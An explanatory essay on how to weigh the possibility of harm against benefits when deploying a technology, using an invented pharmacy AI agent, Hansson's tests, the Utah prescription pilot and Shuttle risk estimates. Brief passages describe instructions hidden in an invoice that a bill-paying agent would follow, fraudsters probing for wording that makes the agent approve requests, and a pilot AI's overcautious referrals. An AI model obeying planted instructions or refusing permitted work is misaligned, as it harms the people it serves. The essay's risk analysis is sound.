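# "Something could go wrong" as an argument against deploying a technology, and how to make a risk-benefit case

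## One deployment decision argued in two ways

People who oppose the use of a new technology often start from the fact that it can do harm. A driverless car could hit a child, or software that runs a power grid could black out a city. Such statements are usually true, but whether they are good reasons to keep the technology out of use depends on how likely the harm is, how bad it would be, what the technology is good for, what happens without it, and how much precautions would help. Risk analysis is the discipline that deals with these questions. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2005), in *The Epistemology of Technological Risk*, traces it to the late 1960s, when public concern about new technologies created a demand for exact knowledge of their dangers.

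An analyst making the full argument compares the available options by the likelihood and severity of their harms, their benefits, and the effect of any precautions. These parts are easiest to see in a single decision, argued first without the comparison and then with it.

### A pharmacy chain considers an AI agent

This case and all its numbers are invented. A pharmacy chain handles 1,000,000 repeat prescriptions a year, which are renewals of medicines that patients already take. Pharmacists currently approve them. The chain is considering giving the job to an AI agent, which is an AI system that takes actions through software tools, over many steps, with little human direction. The agent would read the patient's record, check the dose and the other medicines, and approve or refuse the renewal.

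When the chain's managers discuss the plan, one of them objects that the agent could approve a lethal dose. Nobody can rule that out, so the manager concludes that the chain should not use the agent. Hansson calls this a mere possibility argument, one that relies only on the fact that the outcome can occur.

A second manager also objects, and brings a table of serious harms a year. Pharmacists' errors now cause 20, and delays cause another 60 among patients who run out of a medicine while a request waits in the queue, for a total of 80. The agent works at night and at weekends, and the manager expects it to halve the delay harms to 30. The harms from its own errors are much harder to predict. The estimate is between 10 and 100 a year, where 100 is the highest rate that the chain's testing could not exclude. The total with the agent is therefore between 40 and 130. The break-even point is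 50 harms from the agent's errors, since 30 + 50 equals today's 80. The manager objects because the chain does not know whether the agent's errors would cause more or fewer than 50.

A third manager then proposes changing the plan so that the agent passes the riskiest 10% of prescriptions to a pharmacist. Suppose this tenth contains 70% of the agent's harmful errors and the pharmacist catches 80% of those. If the agent makes 100 harmful errors, 44 remain, of which 14 are errors the pharmacist misses and 30 are in prescriptions the pharmacist doesn't review. The reviewed prescriptions are still delayed as before. If delay harms are spread evenly, the reviewed tenth accounts for 6 a year, and those in the other nine tenths drop from 54 to 27, for a total of 33. The worst case is then 44 + 33 = 77 harms a year.

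| Serious harms a year (all invented) | Pharmacists, as today | Agent for everything | Agent, with the riskiest 10% reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| From errors | 20 | 10 to 100 | 4.4 to 44 |
| From delays | 60 | 30 | 33 |
| Total | 80 | 40 to 130 | 37.4 to 77 |

The worst case of 77 is only just below the 80, and it depends on the assumptions. If the pharmacist catches 75% of the errors instead of 80%, it rises to 80.5. It also exceeds 80 if more than a fifth of the delay harms fall on the reviewed tenth, which is plausible because the patients on the riskiest medicines may be the ones most harmed by waiting.

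### The basic vocabulary

Likelihood is the probability of a harm over a stated period or number of uses. The pharmacists' 20 errors in a million prescriptions come to 1 in 50,000 per prescription, and the agent's range is 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. The period or number of uses the speaker has in mind matters, because a risk of 1 in 10,000 per prescription is remote for a patient with four renewals a year but means about two serious harms a week across the chain.

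Severity is how bad the harm is if it happens, including how many people it reaches and whether anyone can undo it. The second manager's table is crude because it counts a death and a week in hospital each as one serious harm. If the agent's errors kill more often than delays do, the agent could lower the total number of serious harms and still raise the number of deaths, and the table would not show it.

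To calculate expected harm, the analyst multiplies the likelihood of each possible harm by its severity and adds up the results. In Hansson's example, an operation has a 1% probability of an accident that kills five people and a 2% probability of a different accident that kills one, so the expected number of deaths is 0.01 × 5 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.07. In the pharmacy, every serious harm counts as one, so the expected harm is the number of prescriptions times the likelihood of serious harm per prescription.

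The baseline is what would happen without the deployment, including existing harms. Here it is 80 harms a year. Three quarters of them come from delay, which is easy to overlook because no one makes a visible error. The first manager used no baseline, and so in effect compared the agent with a pharmacy where nobody is harmed.

A mitigation is a measure, such as the pharmacist's review, that makes a harm less likely or less severe. Residual risk is the risk that remains once mitigations are in place. For the agent's own errors, this risk is between 4.4 and 44 serious harms a year.

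### Three questions about any risk

Many risk analysts still use the definition in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981). Under this definition, a risk analysis answers three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be if it did happen. The answers for each scenario form one line of a table, with the scenario *s*, its probability *p*, and a measure *x* of the damage. The risk is the whole set of these triplets, {(*sᵢ*, *pᵢ*, *xᵢ*)}. One line in the pharmacy's table might list the scenario that the agent renews a diabetes drug for a patient whose kidneys have begun to fail, its probability per year, and a measure of the injury.

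Kaplan and Garrick distinguish risk from hazard, which they define as a source of danger. The ocean is a hazard. Crossing it in a rowboat is a great risk, but crossing it in a liner is a small one, because the liner is a safeguard. In their notation, a hazard is the same list as a risk with the probabilities left out, a set of pairs (*sᵢ*, *xᵢ*). The first manager's objection is one such pair, with the wrong approval as the scenario and death as the consequence. The manager has correctly identified a hazard and answered two of the three questions, but has not answered how likely the scenario is.

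Kaplan and Garrick also reject the common formula that risk is probability times consequence, and prefer to say that it is probability *and* consequence. The product hides differences that people may care about. Suppose the agent causes 50 scattered injuries every year. Now suppose instead that it causes none in most years, but each year there is a 1 in 20 chance of a faulty update that injures 1,000 patients in one night. The expected harm is 50 injuries a year in both cases. To distinguish them, Kaplan and Garrick arrange the scenarios by severity and add up the probabilities from the worst one downwards. The resulting curve shows, for each level of damage, the probability of at least that much, and it is very different for the two pharmacies.

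An obvious objection to any such table is that its author cannot have thought of everything. Kaplan and Garrick met this objection in the dispute over a large American study of reactor safety, which critics distrusted because of the accidents missing from its list. They grant the point but deny that it settles whether to build reactors, since whatever people do instead also needs a risk analysis, and that analysis will be incomplete too. They propose adding a line for "other" scenarios and estimating its frequency from the years of experience in which nothing of the kind has happened. This seems right as far as it goes, but one list can be more incomplete than another. The chain has long records of pharmacists' errors and none of the agent's, so the "other" line should have a larger figure in the agent's column.

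### Five meanings of "risk"

Arguments like the one at the pharmacy go wrong partly because the speakers use "risk" to mean different things. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson, 2004) distinguishes five uses of the word. It can mean an unwanted event that may or may not occur, such as an overdose. It can mean the cause of such an event, as when a manager calls the agent itself a risk. It can mean the probability of the event, such as 1 in 10,000. It can mean the statistical expectation, which is the expected harm of the previous paragraphs, here 100 serious harms a year. Finally, in decision theory, a choice "under risk" is one made with known probabilities.

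Engineers mostly use the third and fourth senses, and the fourth is standard in professional risk analysis. The first two are common in everyday speech. So if a manager says the risk is a lethal dose and a colleague answers that the risk is one in a hundred thousand, both may be correct, and each may think the other has missed the point.

Hansson does not think the fourth sense captures everything that matters. An expectation value leaves out who bears the danger and who gains from it. In the pharmacy, the company saves wages and some patients get their medicine sooner, but the patients harmed by the agent's errors may be different people. The totals in the table are the same however much these groups overlap.

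### Known and unknown probabilities

The fifth sense depends on the distinction between risk and uncertainty, which bears directly on the range of 10 to 100. Decision theorists speak of risk when the decision-maker knows the probability of each outcome, and of uncertainty when the probabilities are unknown or only partly known. In Hansson's illustration, a gambler at a fair roulette wheel can calculate every chance, while an explorer entering an unmapped jungle knows that it holds tigers and snakes but can only guess at the chance of an attack. The jungle may also hold dangerous creatures that nobody has described. Hansson thinks that decisions about new technology are more like the explorer's than the gambler's. He calls the habit of treating them like roulette the "tuxedo syndrome" and warns that it gives an illusion of control.

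The pharmacy's table mixes the two. The figure of 20 errors by pharmacists comes from years of counting, so the chain can treat that rate as known. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) would class the agent's range as a partially determined probability, which analysts express as an interval. The agent could also fail in ways that no one at the chain has imagined, and for those failures even the interval is a guess.

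Kaplan and Garrick draw a different lesson from missing data. They use "frequency" for what repeated trials would show and "probability" for a degree of confidence. Someone without data therefore has only probability to work with, and should spread their confidence over the possible frequencies. Suppose the chain's analyst considers every error count from 10 to 100 equally credible. The average is then 55, and the total with the agent is 85, slightly worse than today. A second analyst might consider each *proportional* step equally credible, so that a count between 10 and 20 is as likely as one between 50 and 100. The average is then about 39 and the total about 69, clearly better than today. Kaplan and Garrick hold that two rational people with the same evidence must reach the same assessment, but when the only evidence is an interval, it is hard to see what would compel these two analysts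 to agree.

For the unrestricted agent, the two ways of filling the gap support opposite conclusions. For the version with review, every value in the range gives a total below 80, so the comparison comes out the same whichever analyst is right, provided that the range and the assumptions about review hold. Judging that they hold also involves uncertainty. Hansson points out that experts have been wrong before, and that for everyone else the chance that they are wrong again can be a large part of the danger.

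### Delaying, restricting and trying out

The chain has options besides deploying or rejecting the agent, though the first two managers spoke as if it didn't. It could wait a year in the hope that someone produces a better estimate, but another 80 serious harms would occur in that time if nothing else changes. It could restrict the agent, as the third manager proposed. It could also run a trial in which a pharmacist checks every approval before the medicine leaves the shop. The trial would postpone much of the gain from speed, but it would provide the missing error rate.

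Utah has faced a real decision of this kind. In January 2026 the state announced an agreement with the company Doctronic under which an AI system renews prescriptions for chronic conditions. In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), a body of clinicians that advises the state, asked the state to suspend the programme immediately pending further discussion. Its members argued that each refill calls for clinical reassessment, and that patients who go without it may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. They also objected that the state had told them of the agreement only after the system was live. In its letter, the board goes further than the first manager did, because it explains how the harm would come about. But it doesn't estimate how often that would happen, or say how often patients get a real reassessment under the present arrangements.

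State officials refused to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) describes a trial in three phases. In the first, a physician approves every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy. In the second, the review comes soon afterwards, and in the third, physicians check a random sample. The system may not start new prescriptions or handle controlled substances, and it must pass complex cases to a physician.

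Two weeks later, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy set out the comparison at length in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026). The question was whether the system should have to consult a patient's full health record. The office observed that many ordinary renewals go through without one. In most American states, for example, a pharmacist who cannot reach the prescriber may give an emergency refill from the dispensing history alone. The office conceded that this is only a partial defence, because a full record matters most in long-term illness. It considered requiring the record or changing nothing, but recommended encouraging the record's use and documenting why patients decline. It also proposed tighter rules for particular drugs, including the removal of flecainide, a heart-rhythm medicine.

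The memorandum follows the same structure as the second manager's table but leaves out the central number, the system's rate of harmful errors. The officials call the safety gain from a compulsory record "modest" and the residual risks "limited". The risk analyst Paté-Cornell describes this as the usual difference between qualitative and quantitative assessment, since qualitative assessment expresses risks in adjectives.

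The trial has begun to produce figures, but not yet a rate of serious harm. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases in the first five months, and that the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. Where it declined to renew, they judged 31% of the referrals overly cautious. The sample was small and the physicians were Doctronic's own; the state has started an independent review. Agreement rates also don't measure serious harm, because a disagreement may be harmless and a small sample could easily miss an error that injures one patient in 10,000. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) reports that the state announced three more clinical pilots on October 5, 2026. One is for refills, and its prescribers again check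 each renewal before it reaches the patient, moving to review afterward only in later phases.

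## When the mere possibility of harm counts as a reason

The first manager at the pharmacy argued that the chain should not use the AI agent because it could approve a lethal dose. Many arguments about new technology have this form, and some of them are good. *Great Uncertainty About Small Things* (Hansson, 2005) sets out the argument step by step and offers two tests for telling the better ones from the worse. The paper is about nanotechnology, the engineering of materials and devices on the scale of molecules.

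### The negative and the positive form

The negative form has two premises and a conclusion:

- A can lead to B.
- B should not happen.
- So A should not be done.

Here A might be the development of nanotechnology and B the invention of new ways to control people's minds. The positive form differs only in that B is good: A can lead to B, B should happen, so A should be done. Hansson again uses the example of nanotechnology, which could produce tiny devices that clear blocked arteries. An essay from the venture capital firm a16z forecasts that people with AI will be able to take on challenges as large as curing all diseases. A reader who takes from this only that AI *could* cure all diseases, and concludes that companies should build it quickly, has used the positive form.

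Neither form is deductively valid, because the premises can be true and the conclusion false. Driving a child with a burst appendix to hospital can lead to a fatal crash, and a fatal crash should not happen, but the parent should still drive. In the positive form, spending the rent on lottery tickets can bring in a fortune, and a fortune would be welcome, but buying the tickets is still a mistake. The premises of Hansson's two nanotechnology examples could all be true at once, yet one argument concludes that people should develop nanotechnology and the other that they shouldn't. This would be impossible if both arguments were valid.

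The speaker may have left out a premise, most obviously "never do what can lead to serious harm". Adding it makes the negative form valid, but it also rules out every option, including refusal. The pharmacy can't use the agent, because the agent can approve a lethal dose. It can't carry on as it does today, because pharmacists can approve a lethal dose too, and a patient can die while a request waits in the queue. It can't use the agent with a pharmacist's review, because the pharmacist can miss an error. And the chain can't close its shops, because some patients would go without medicine. Hansson observes that almost any action could start a social conflict that ends in war, and that the same is true of failing to act. Because the rule excludes every option, it gives no guidance. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes this objection to strong forms of the precautionary principle, a family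 of rules that call for or permit protective action before anyone has proven a harm.

### A pistol and a drug carrier

A more modest rule would be to avoid anything that could lead to serious harm if we lose nothing by avoiding it. Hansson gives the example of a visitor to an arms factory who picks up a newly finished pistol, puts it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun. Someone tells him not to, because it could be loaded. Nobody has any reason to think it is, but Hansson considers it reasonable to heed the warning, and that seems right.

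Hansson contrasts this with a call to stop research on nanodevices that would carry a drug to the right organ and release it there. The argument is that the devices may have severe toxic effects that are discovered only after many years of use. He finds this much less persuasive, because the devices might also cure diseases better than existing treatments do.

The two cases differ in whether the decision requires an estimate of the probability of harm. Let *p* be the probability that an action causes a harm and *L* the size of the loss, and let *q* be the probability that it brings a benefit and *G* the size of the gain. Judged by expected value, refusing is better when *pL* > *qG*. For the pistol, *L* is a life and *qG* is the value of a joke. The inequality holds unless *p* is extremely small, so the visitor can decide without estimating *p*. For the nanodevices, both sides could be large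 and nobody knows *p* or *q*. The warning shows only that *p* is above zero, so either side could still be larger.

The pistol case also depends on background knowledge. People know how a pistol kills, and that guns have killed people who believed them to be empty. If the bystander had warned that pulling the trigger might start a war, the visitor could reasonably have ignored the warning, even though refraining would have meant giving up no more. So it isn't quite enough that refusing means giving up nothing; there must also be some specific connection between the action and the harm.

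The mere possibility of harm can be reason enough to deny an AI agent access it doesn't need. Suppose a company uses an agent to write its newsletter, and a technician proposes giving it the password to the payroll system. The agent has no use for the password, so "it could misuse it" is a sufficient reason to withhold it, and nobody needs to estimate how often such agents misuse passwords. The same objection is much weaker for an agent whose job is to run the payroll, because that agent needs the password.

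Sometimes "can" is shorthand for a claim about probability. In a dialogue that Hansson invents, one person tells another to stop smoking because cigarettes can kill. The smoker answers that newspapers say the same of eggs, meat and milk. The first speaker replies that those dangers are uncertain, whereas scientists have shown that about half of smokers die prematurely. This reply turns a mere possibility argument into an argument from probability. Hansson thinks people often repair their arguments like this when challenged, so it is worth asking what the speaker means by "can" before dismissing the argument. For many future technologies, though, nobody can give a probability, and Hansson designed his tests for those cases.

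### Testing a possibility against other possibilities

Anyone can produce an unlimited number of mere possibility arguments. A new medicine could have unpredicted lethal side effects, and terrorists could find a use for almost any new device. It is therefore easy to make the mistake of considering only the possibilities that somebody has happened to mention, or only those that suit one's existing view. Hansson, in *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?*, adds that the selection is especially likely to be biased when resourceful or passionate groups are active on only one side. He recommends searching for further possibilities that count against the original argument.

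The test of alternative effects involves looking for another possible result of the same action. A result at least as plausible and as important as the feared harm defeats the argument. Hansson applies the test to the fear that nanotechnology will produce insect-sized flying robots that armies could use for attack. The robots could also gather intelligence, which might prevent a war if countries that are well informed about each other are less likely to fight. An opponent can reply that terrorists might use the robots too, and a supporter can reply that the robots would make it harder for terrorists to hide. Hansson leaves the dispute open. He thinks the test is useful because it makes people examine their assumptions, such as that better intelligence leads to peace.

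Someone could use an AI agent that searches software for security flaws to break into a hospital's network, but the hospital could use it to find and repair the flaw first. That possible benefit defeats the warning only if it is at least as plausible as the harm. If hospitals take months to install repairs and an attacker can break in within an afternoon, the warning stands. The dispute is then about how quickly hospitals install repairs, which is measurable.

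The test of alternative causes is to look for ways the same outcome could come about without the action. Hansson's example is the fear of a "nano divide" between people who have access to nanotechnology and people who don't. Any useful new technology could create such a divide, including whatever would be funded in place of nanotechnology, so the fear is not an objection to nanotechnology in particular. The test also applies to hoped-for benefits. Nanotechnology might make it cheap to remove salt from seawater, but so might biotechnology, and nobody knows which is more likely to succeed, so the hope may support research in general but not one field over the other.

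An AI agent that pays a company's bills could pay a forged invoice, but clerks do that too, so the possibility alone is not a reason to reject the agent. A more specific worry might be a reason, such as that a fraudster could hide instructions in the invoice that the agent would follow but a clerk would never see, or that the agent could repeat a single mistake ten thousand times overnight. In the pharmacy example, the first manager's objection does not count, since pharmacists can also approve lethal doses. The second manager's does, because the chain's testing could not rule out an error rate five times that of the pharmacists.

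This test is different from excusing one danger by pointing to a larger one, which Hansson (2004) calls the sheer size fallacy, one of ten in his article *Fallacies of Risk*. His example, in excerpts published by the climate scientist Judith Curry (2013), is the claim that people must accept a chemical because it is less dangerous than lightning. That claim fails because nobody is choosing between the chemical and lightning. This test compares the agent with the clerk because the company is choosing between them.

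When a warning fails either test, it doesn't follow that the action should go ahead. Hansson's layout of the tests ends with that conclusion, but he corrects it in a note. If the two possibilities are equally weighty, the second only cancels the first. Suppose the security agent is as likely to protect the hospital as to harm it, with equal stakes. That removes one reason to reject the agent without giving the hospital a reason to buy it.

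Both tests rely on the phrase "no less plausible", and a critic could say that plausibility is just probability under another name. Hansson anticipates this objection. The condition is also met when nobody can tell which possibility is more plausible, and he includes it to stop people from arguing from bare possibilities when there is evidence about likelihood. This is a good answer where such evidence exists. Where there is none, letting two possibilities cancel because nobody can rank them looks much like assigning them equal probabilities. Hopster, who writes about how moral values may change, would also exclude possibilities with no serious chance of coming true, but notes that exactly what this requires has received little study.

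### Hansson's five-step procedure

In 2011 Hansson made the two tests part of a longer procedure for assessing mere possibility arguments about future technologies:

1. Search for mere possibility arguments that point in different directions.
2. Evaluate them scientifically, which may make some more specific and refute others.
3. Apply the two tests to those that remain.
4. Judge how serious the survivors are by their novelty, by whether their effects have limits in space and time, and by whether they interfere with complex systems.
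5. Look for a course of action that will be defensible in retrospect.

Scientists can dismiss some frightening possibilities early in the evaluation. In 1969 a letter in the journal *Nature* warned that polywater, a supposed new form of water, might convert all the natural water on Earth and end life. The claim was chemically implausible, and researchers soon showed that polywater didn't exist. Scientists can also reach a decisive conclusion without absolute certainty. Nobody can prove that the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella will never contribute to autism in anyone, but researchers have found no difference in autism between vaccinated and unvaccinated people, and no one has offered a plausible mechanism. Hansson points out that it is equally a mere possibility that strawberry ice cream causes autism, or that the vaccine protects against it. He concludes that the mere possibility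 of the vaccine causing autism should not influence practical decisions.

The criteria in the fourth step help with dangers that nobody can name. Hansson imagines a genetically altered earthworm that aerates the soil better and would eventually replace the common one. Even if its makers had answered every specific worry, he thinks it would be rational to refuse because the worm might have bad effects that no one has thought of. The same objection to a second bridge between Sweden and Denmark would be silly, because both building it and not building it might lead to nuclear war through some unforeseeable chain of events. Unlike a second bridge, the worm would be something new, would spread without limit, and would disturb an ecosystem that people might be unable to restore.

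The criteria can also reduce concern. Physicists have sometimes feared that a more powerful particle accelerator would create a form of matter that consumes the Earth. But particles from space constantly strike the planet with the same or higher energies, so the accelerator's collisions are less novel than they seem.

For AI agents, much depends on which systems the agent can affect. If an agent works on a copy of one company's records, and the company can delete the copy, most of what might go wrong is limited in how far it can spread and how long it can last. Those limits no longer hold when the agent can send messages and change settings on other people's systems.

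In the last step, which Hansson calls hypothetical retrospection, the decision-maker imagines looking back on the decision from each possible outcome. Suppose the pharmacy's agent makes an error that kills a patient. Managers who had first tried the agent under supervision could defend their decision better than managers who had let it approve everything from the first day. Managers who had refused to use the agent would also have to answer for the patients harmed by delay.

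### "We cannot know, so it will be fine"

People can also make the opposite mistake of treating ignorance as a reason for confidence. The economist Tyler Cowen was accused of this over his 2023 Marginal Revolution post *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*. The post is about existential risk from AI, roughly the risk that AI causes human extinction or an equally final catastrophe. Cowen argues that nobody foresaw the long-run effects of the printing press or fossil fuels, and that nobody can foresee those of AI. He recommends "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario as unlikely, including extinction. He also suspects that people who discuss existential risk at length become too pessimistic, because destruction is easier to describe than how a future world would hold together.

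Cowen still supports work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, and has funded some of it. He also considers the objection that you wouldn't board a plane if you were radically uncertain whether it could land. He answers that staying on the ground is not an option, because the long period of American dominance and slow technological change is ending anyway and there is no "ongoing stasis" to choose. Since people will face upheaval either way, he wants them to get something in return, and he thinks AI offers a great deal, including more freely available intelligence, help against other existential risks, and a longer period of American leadership. He concludes that "we should take the plunge".

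Scott Alexander replied to Cowen in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. The fallacy is to reason that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. Alexander looks for a stronger version of Cowen's argument and rejects three candidates.

Cowen might mean that things very rarely kill off humanity, so the chance that AI will do so must also be very low unless there is strong evidence otherwise. Alexander asks what people would say if astronomers saw a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth, when there would be no past cases to estimate the odds from. With AI, the estimate depends on which past cases people choose. About a hundred major inventions since the beginning of agriculture have failed to kill everyone, which suggests a rate near 0%. But Alexander also counts about a dozen times in human evolution when a more intelligent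 species succeeded a less intelligent one and wiped it out every time, which suggests a rate near 100%.

Cowen might instead mean that extinction is only one of many possible futures, so if there are a hundred, its chance is 1%. In Alexander's starship example, the aliens could be scientists, missionaries, or traders who need uranium, and anyone can extend the list until death looks as unlikely as they like. These possibilities are not equally specific or equally likely, so counting them doesn't give a probability. Cowen might also mean that a danger counts as zero until someone proves it. Alexander recalls doctors who said there was no evidence that the new coronavirus spread between people, before anyone had studied whether it did.

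Alexander is right that total ignorance is no reason to expect safety. But he also says that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%, and a person who knows nothing about three rival outcomes cannot give each of them 50%. The probability depends on how one divides up the possibilities, which was his complaint about the list of a hundred futures. He attributes his own estimate, a 33% chance that AI causes human extinction, to long thought about the question rather than to this rule.

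Cowen's case is also stronger than Alexander allows. Alexander's quotations leave out the plane, the end of stasis and the support for alignment work. In the full Marginal Revolution post, Cowen gives a baseline and lists benefits, so his conclusion doesn't rest on uncertainty alone. His suspicion of long pessimistic arguments resembles Hansson's warning about the biased selection of possibilities. AI's possible help against other existential risks is also a legitimate counter-possibility under the test of alternative effects.

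But the comparison is incomplete, because even if the world is going to change anyway, some changes may be much more dangerous than others, and people might still be able to develop AI more slowly or more carefully. Cowen briefly discusses this option, arguing that waiting would favour China and that international cooperation isn't available. He also predicts that the good from AI will considerably outweigh the bad, which is hard to reconcile with his view that nobody can make such predictions. And unlikely scenarios can be much more likely together than individually. If there were fifty routes to extinction, each with a probability of 0.2%, and no two could both occur, the total would be 10%. Finally, Cowen stresses how new the situation is, but on Hansson's criteria, novelty is a reason to take unknown dangers more seriously.

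### Waiting for proof and waiting for knowledge

Hansson calls it the proof-seeking fallacy to argue that no one should act against X because there is no scientific proof that X is dangerous. This argument treats an unproven danger as zero. In the excerpts in Curry, he explains why a standard that suits science may not suit risk management. Scientists most want to avoid false positives (type I errors), in which they accept an effect that doesn't exist. But when the question is whether a substance is highly toxic, a false negative (type II error), in which they miss a real effect, is often the more serious mistake. Hansson therefore thinks people should stop unprotected exposure to a chemical before the proof is complete. His example assumes fairly strong indications of toxicity, though, which is more than a mere possibility.

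The delay fallacy is the argument that we should make no decision about X now because we will know more about it if we wait. Hansson objects that the problem may get worse in the meantime. Research may also fail to settle the question, or may reveal new uncertainties. Because waiting would nearly always bring more knowledge, the argument can block action indefinitely.

Hansson is thinking mainly of delays to measures that reduce a risk, but as Curry notes, each of the fallacies has a converse. Demanding proof that a technology is harmless can be as unreasonable as demanding proof that it is dangerous. Waiting can also prolong harms that a useful technology would have prevented.

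### Investigating and refusing

The possibility of harm can be a good reason to investigate a technology without being a good reason to refuse it. Giving up the benefits is usually a much bigger sacrifice than investigating, so a smaller chance of harm is enough to justify an investigation. The philosopher Huw Price uses the phrase "big bang, low bar" for the idea that a large enough danger deserves attention even when it seems improbable.

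Early genetic engineers treated possible harm as a reason to pause their work and study the dangers. In July 1974, soon after the first successful experiments, researchers voluntarily paused work with biologically active recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. At a conference in February 1975, they agreed that the dangers were manageable, and they resumed the experiments with safeguards. Hansson considers that decision right given the evidence since then, although some activists still describe the technology as largely unknown and potentially disastrous.

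Refusal can also prevent people from learning that a fear is groundless. Hansson observes that if scientists had heeded the polywater warning, nobody would have tried to repeat the experiments, and we might still not know that the substance doesn't exist. A ban may also stay in place after people learn that it is no longer needed. In the early 1980s many countries permanently barred men who have sex with men from donating blood, to keep HIV out of transfusions. Better blood tests later made a lifelong ban unnecessary, but Hansson reported in 2020 that many countries still had one, and that such policies contributed to a shortage of donors.

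Investigation also takes time and effort, and nobody can investigate everything. Any newly synthesised chemical might conceivably set off a reaction that destroys the ozone layer, but chemists would be foolish to stop work until they had ruled this out for each one. Hansson wants to keep unfounded doomsday scenarios off the agenda partly because they distract from real problems. Even a serious investigation therefore needs a specific reason, such as a plausible mechanism for the harm or one of the features in the fourth step.

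Investigation can also be dangerous. Releasing the altered earthworm to see what happens would be irreversible, so its makers would have to study it in a closed setting before any release. The pharmacy can run a trial more safely, because a pharmacist can check every approval before any medicine leaves the shop. The first manager's objection is enough reason to run that trial, but to refuse the agent altogether, the manager would need some reason to think that its errors would cause more than 50 serious harms a year, the break-even point.

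## Estimating how likely the harm is

The manager at the pharmacy therefore needs to estimate how often the agent makes harmful errors. Analysts usually do this by counting past failures, by working out the steps that could lead to a failure and combining their probabilities, or by asking experts. All of these methods can produce badly wrong estimates.

### Counting past failures

With enough experience of a system, an analyst can estimate its failure rate by dividing the number of failures by the number of uses. Hansson's example is a car's airbag, whose failure rate comes from statistics on collisions of that make. A new model has no such statistics, and its makers can use those of the previous model only if the design is essentially unchanged.

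A reference class is the set of past cases from which an analyst takes a rate. Choosing it is often the hardest part of the estimate, as in the dispute over the safety of NASA's Space Shuttle. The physicist Richard Feynman described that dispute in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, which he wrote for the presidential commission on the 1986 loss of the Shuttle Challenger. Working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, and managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

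A safety officer had estimated the reliability of the Shuttle's solid-fuel boosters by counting failures in earlier rocket flights. Of nearly 2,900 flights, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature rockets, because the count included first flights on which designers were still finding mistakes. He thought special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials objected that these were uncrewed rockets, but they offered no failure rate for crewed ones. The objection could have been a good one, since engineers may well take more care when people are on board. The officials wrote that the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0", and Feynman could not tell whether they meant that it was or that it ought to be. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) quotes Will Willoughby, NASA's former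 head of reliability, as saying that "Statistics don't count for anything".

NASA flew 135 Shuttle missions before retiring the Shuttle in 2011 and lost two of them, or about 1 in 68. The probability of losing two or more would have been about one in a million at the managers' estimated rate and 39% at the engineers' rate.

The average of 1 in 68 also doesn't show how much the risk changed over time. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used 30 years of experience to recalculate the risk at different points in the programme. The risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights, then dropped after each of the two accidents, and ended almost ten times lower than it began. Hamlin's figure for the first flight was 1 in 12, so the engineers had been too optimistic as well. The risk also rose once, by about 80%, after NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the fuel tank and more debris began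 to hit the Shuttle. Nobody could have learned of this increase from the record of earlier flights. A company has the same problem when it updates the model behind an AI agent, because the previous version made the errors it has counted.

### When nothing has gone wrong yet

The record of a new system often contains no serious failures. This doesn't put the failure rate at zero, but it does give an upper limit. Suppose that each of *n* independent trials fails with probability *p*. The probability of getting through all of them without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The analyst looks for the value of *p* at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

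(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

The last step uses the approximation ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p* for small *p*. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. If the true rate were higher than 3/*n*, a clean record would have been less than 5% likely. This makes 3/*n* the 95% upper bound, though the true rate could be far lower.

Suppose the pharmacy chain has tested its agent on 30,000 prescriptions and found no harmful errors. The bound is then 3/30,000, or 100 per million, which is the top of the second manager's range. The chain would need 60,000 prescriptions with no harmful errors to lower the bound to the break-even point of 50 per million, and 150,000 to lower it to the pharmacists' rate of 20 per million.

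Even an agent twice as good as the pharmacists would probably fail this test, because a single harmful error would raise the bound from 20 to about 32 per million. That agent would pass about 22% of the time. An agent exactly as good as the pharmacists would make three harmful errors in 150,000 cases on average, and would have only a 5% chance of making none. Failing the test is therefore poor evidence that the agent is worse than a pharmacist. Proving a driverless car safe takes an enormous number of miles for the same reason.

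Medical researchers use the rule when planning studies. For *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of an inhaled painkiller, researchers planned to follow 1,250 patients. If none had liver trouble, the researchers could be 95% confident that the true rate was below 2.4 per 1,000. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that the rule also applies to subgroups. The bound for a subgroup can be much weaker. If only 300 of the pharmacy's 30,000 test cases were for children, the bound for children is 1 in 100.

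A clean record is also weak evidence of safety if the search for failures was poor. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they studied, and for how long. If the pharmacists who check the agent's test decisions never learn what happened to the patients, they may count some harmful approvals as correct.

The derivation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. If the chain produced its 30,000 cases by making small changes to 300 patient records, the effective *n* may be closer to 300. If the cases left out patients who take ten medicines at once, the bound doesn't apply to those patients.

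The rule also fails with adversaries, because they don't choose their cases at random. Someone trying to get drugs by fraud would look for wording that makes the agent approve the request, and then use it repeatedly. Wording that turns up once in a million ordinary requests could appear in every fraudulent one.

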